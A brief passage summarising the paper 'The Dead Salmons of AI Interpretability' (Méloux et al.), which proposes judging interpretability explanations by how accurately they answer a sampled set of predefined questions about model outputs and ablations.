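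*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) proposes that researchers first list the questions an explanation should answer, such as what the model will output on certain prompts or what will happen after certain ablations, and then judge explanations by how accurately they answer a fresh sample of those questions. Two explanations that give the same answers are equally good for that purpose. If their answers differ, at least one is wrong about something the researcher wanted to know.
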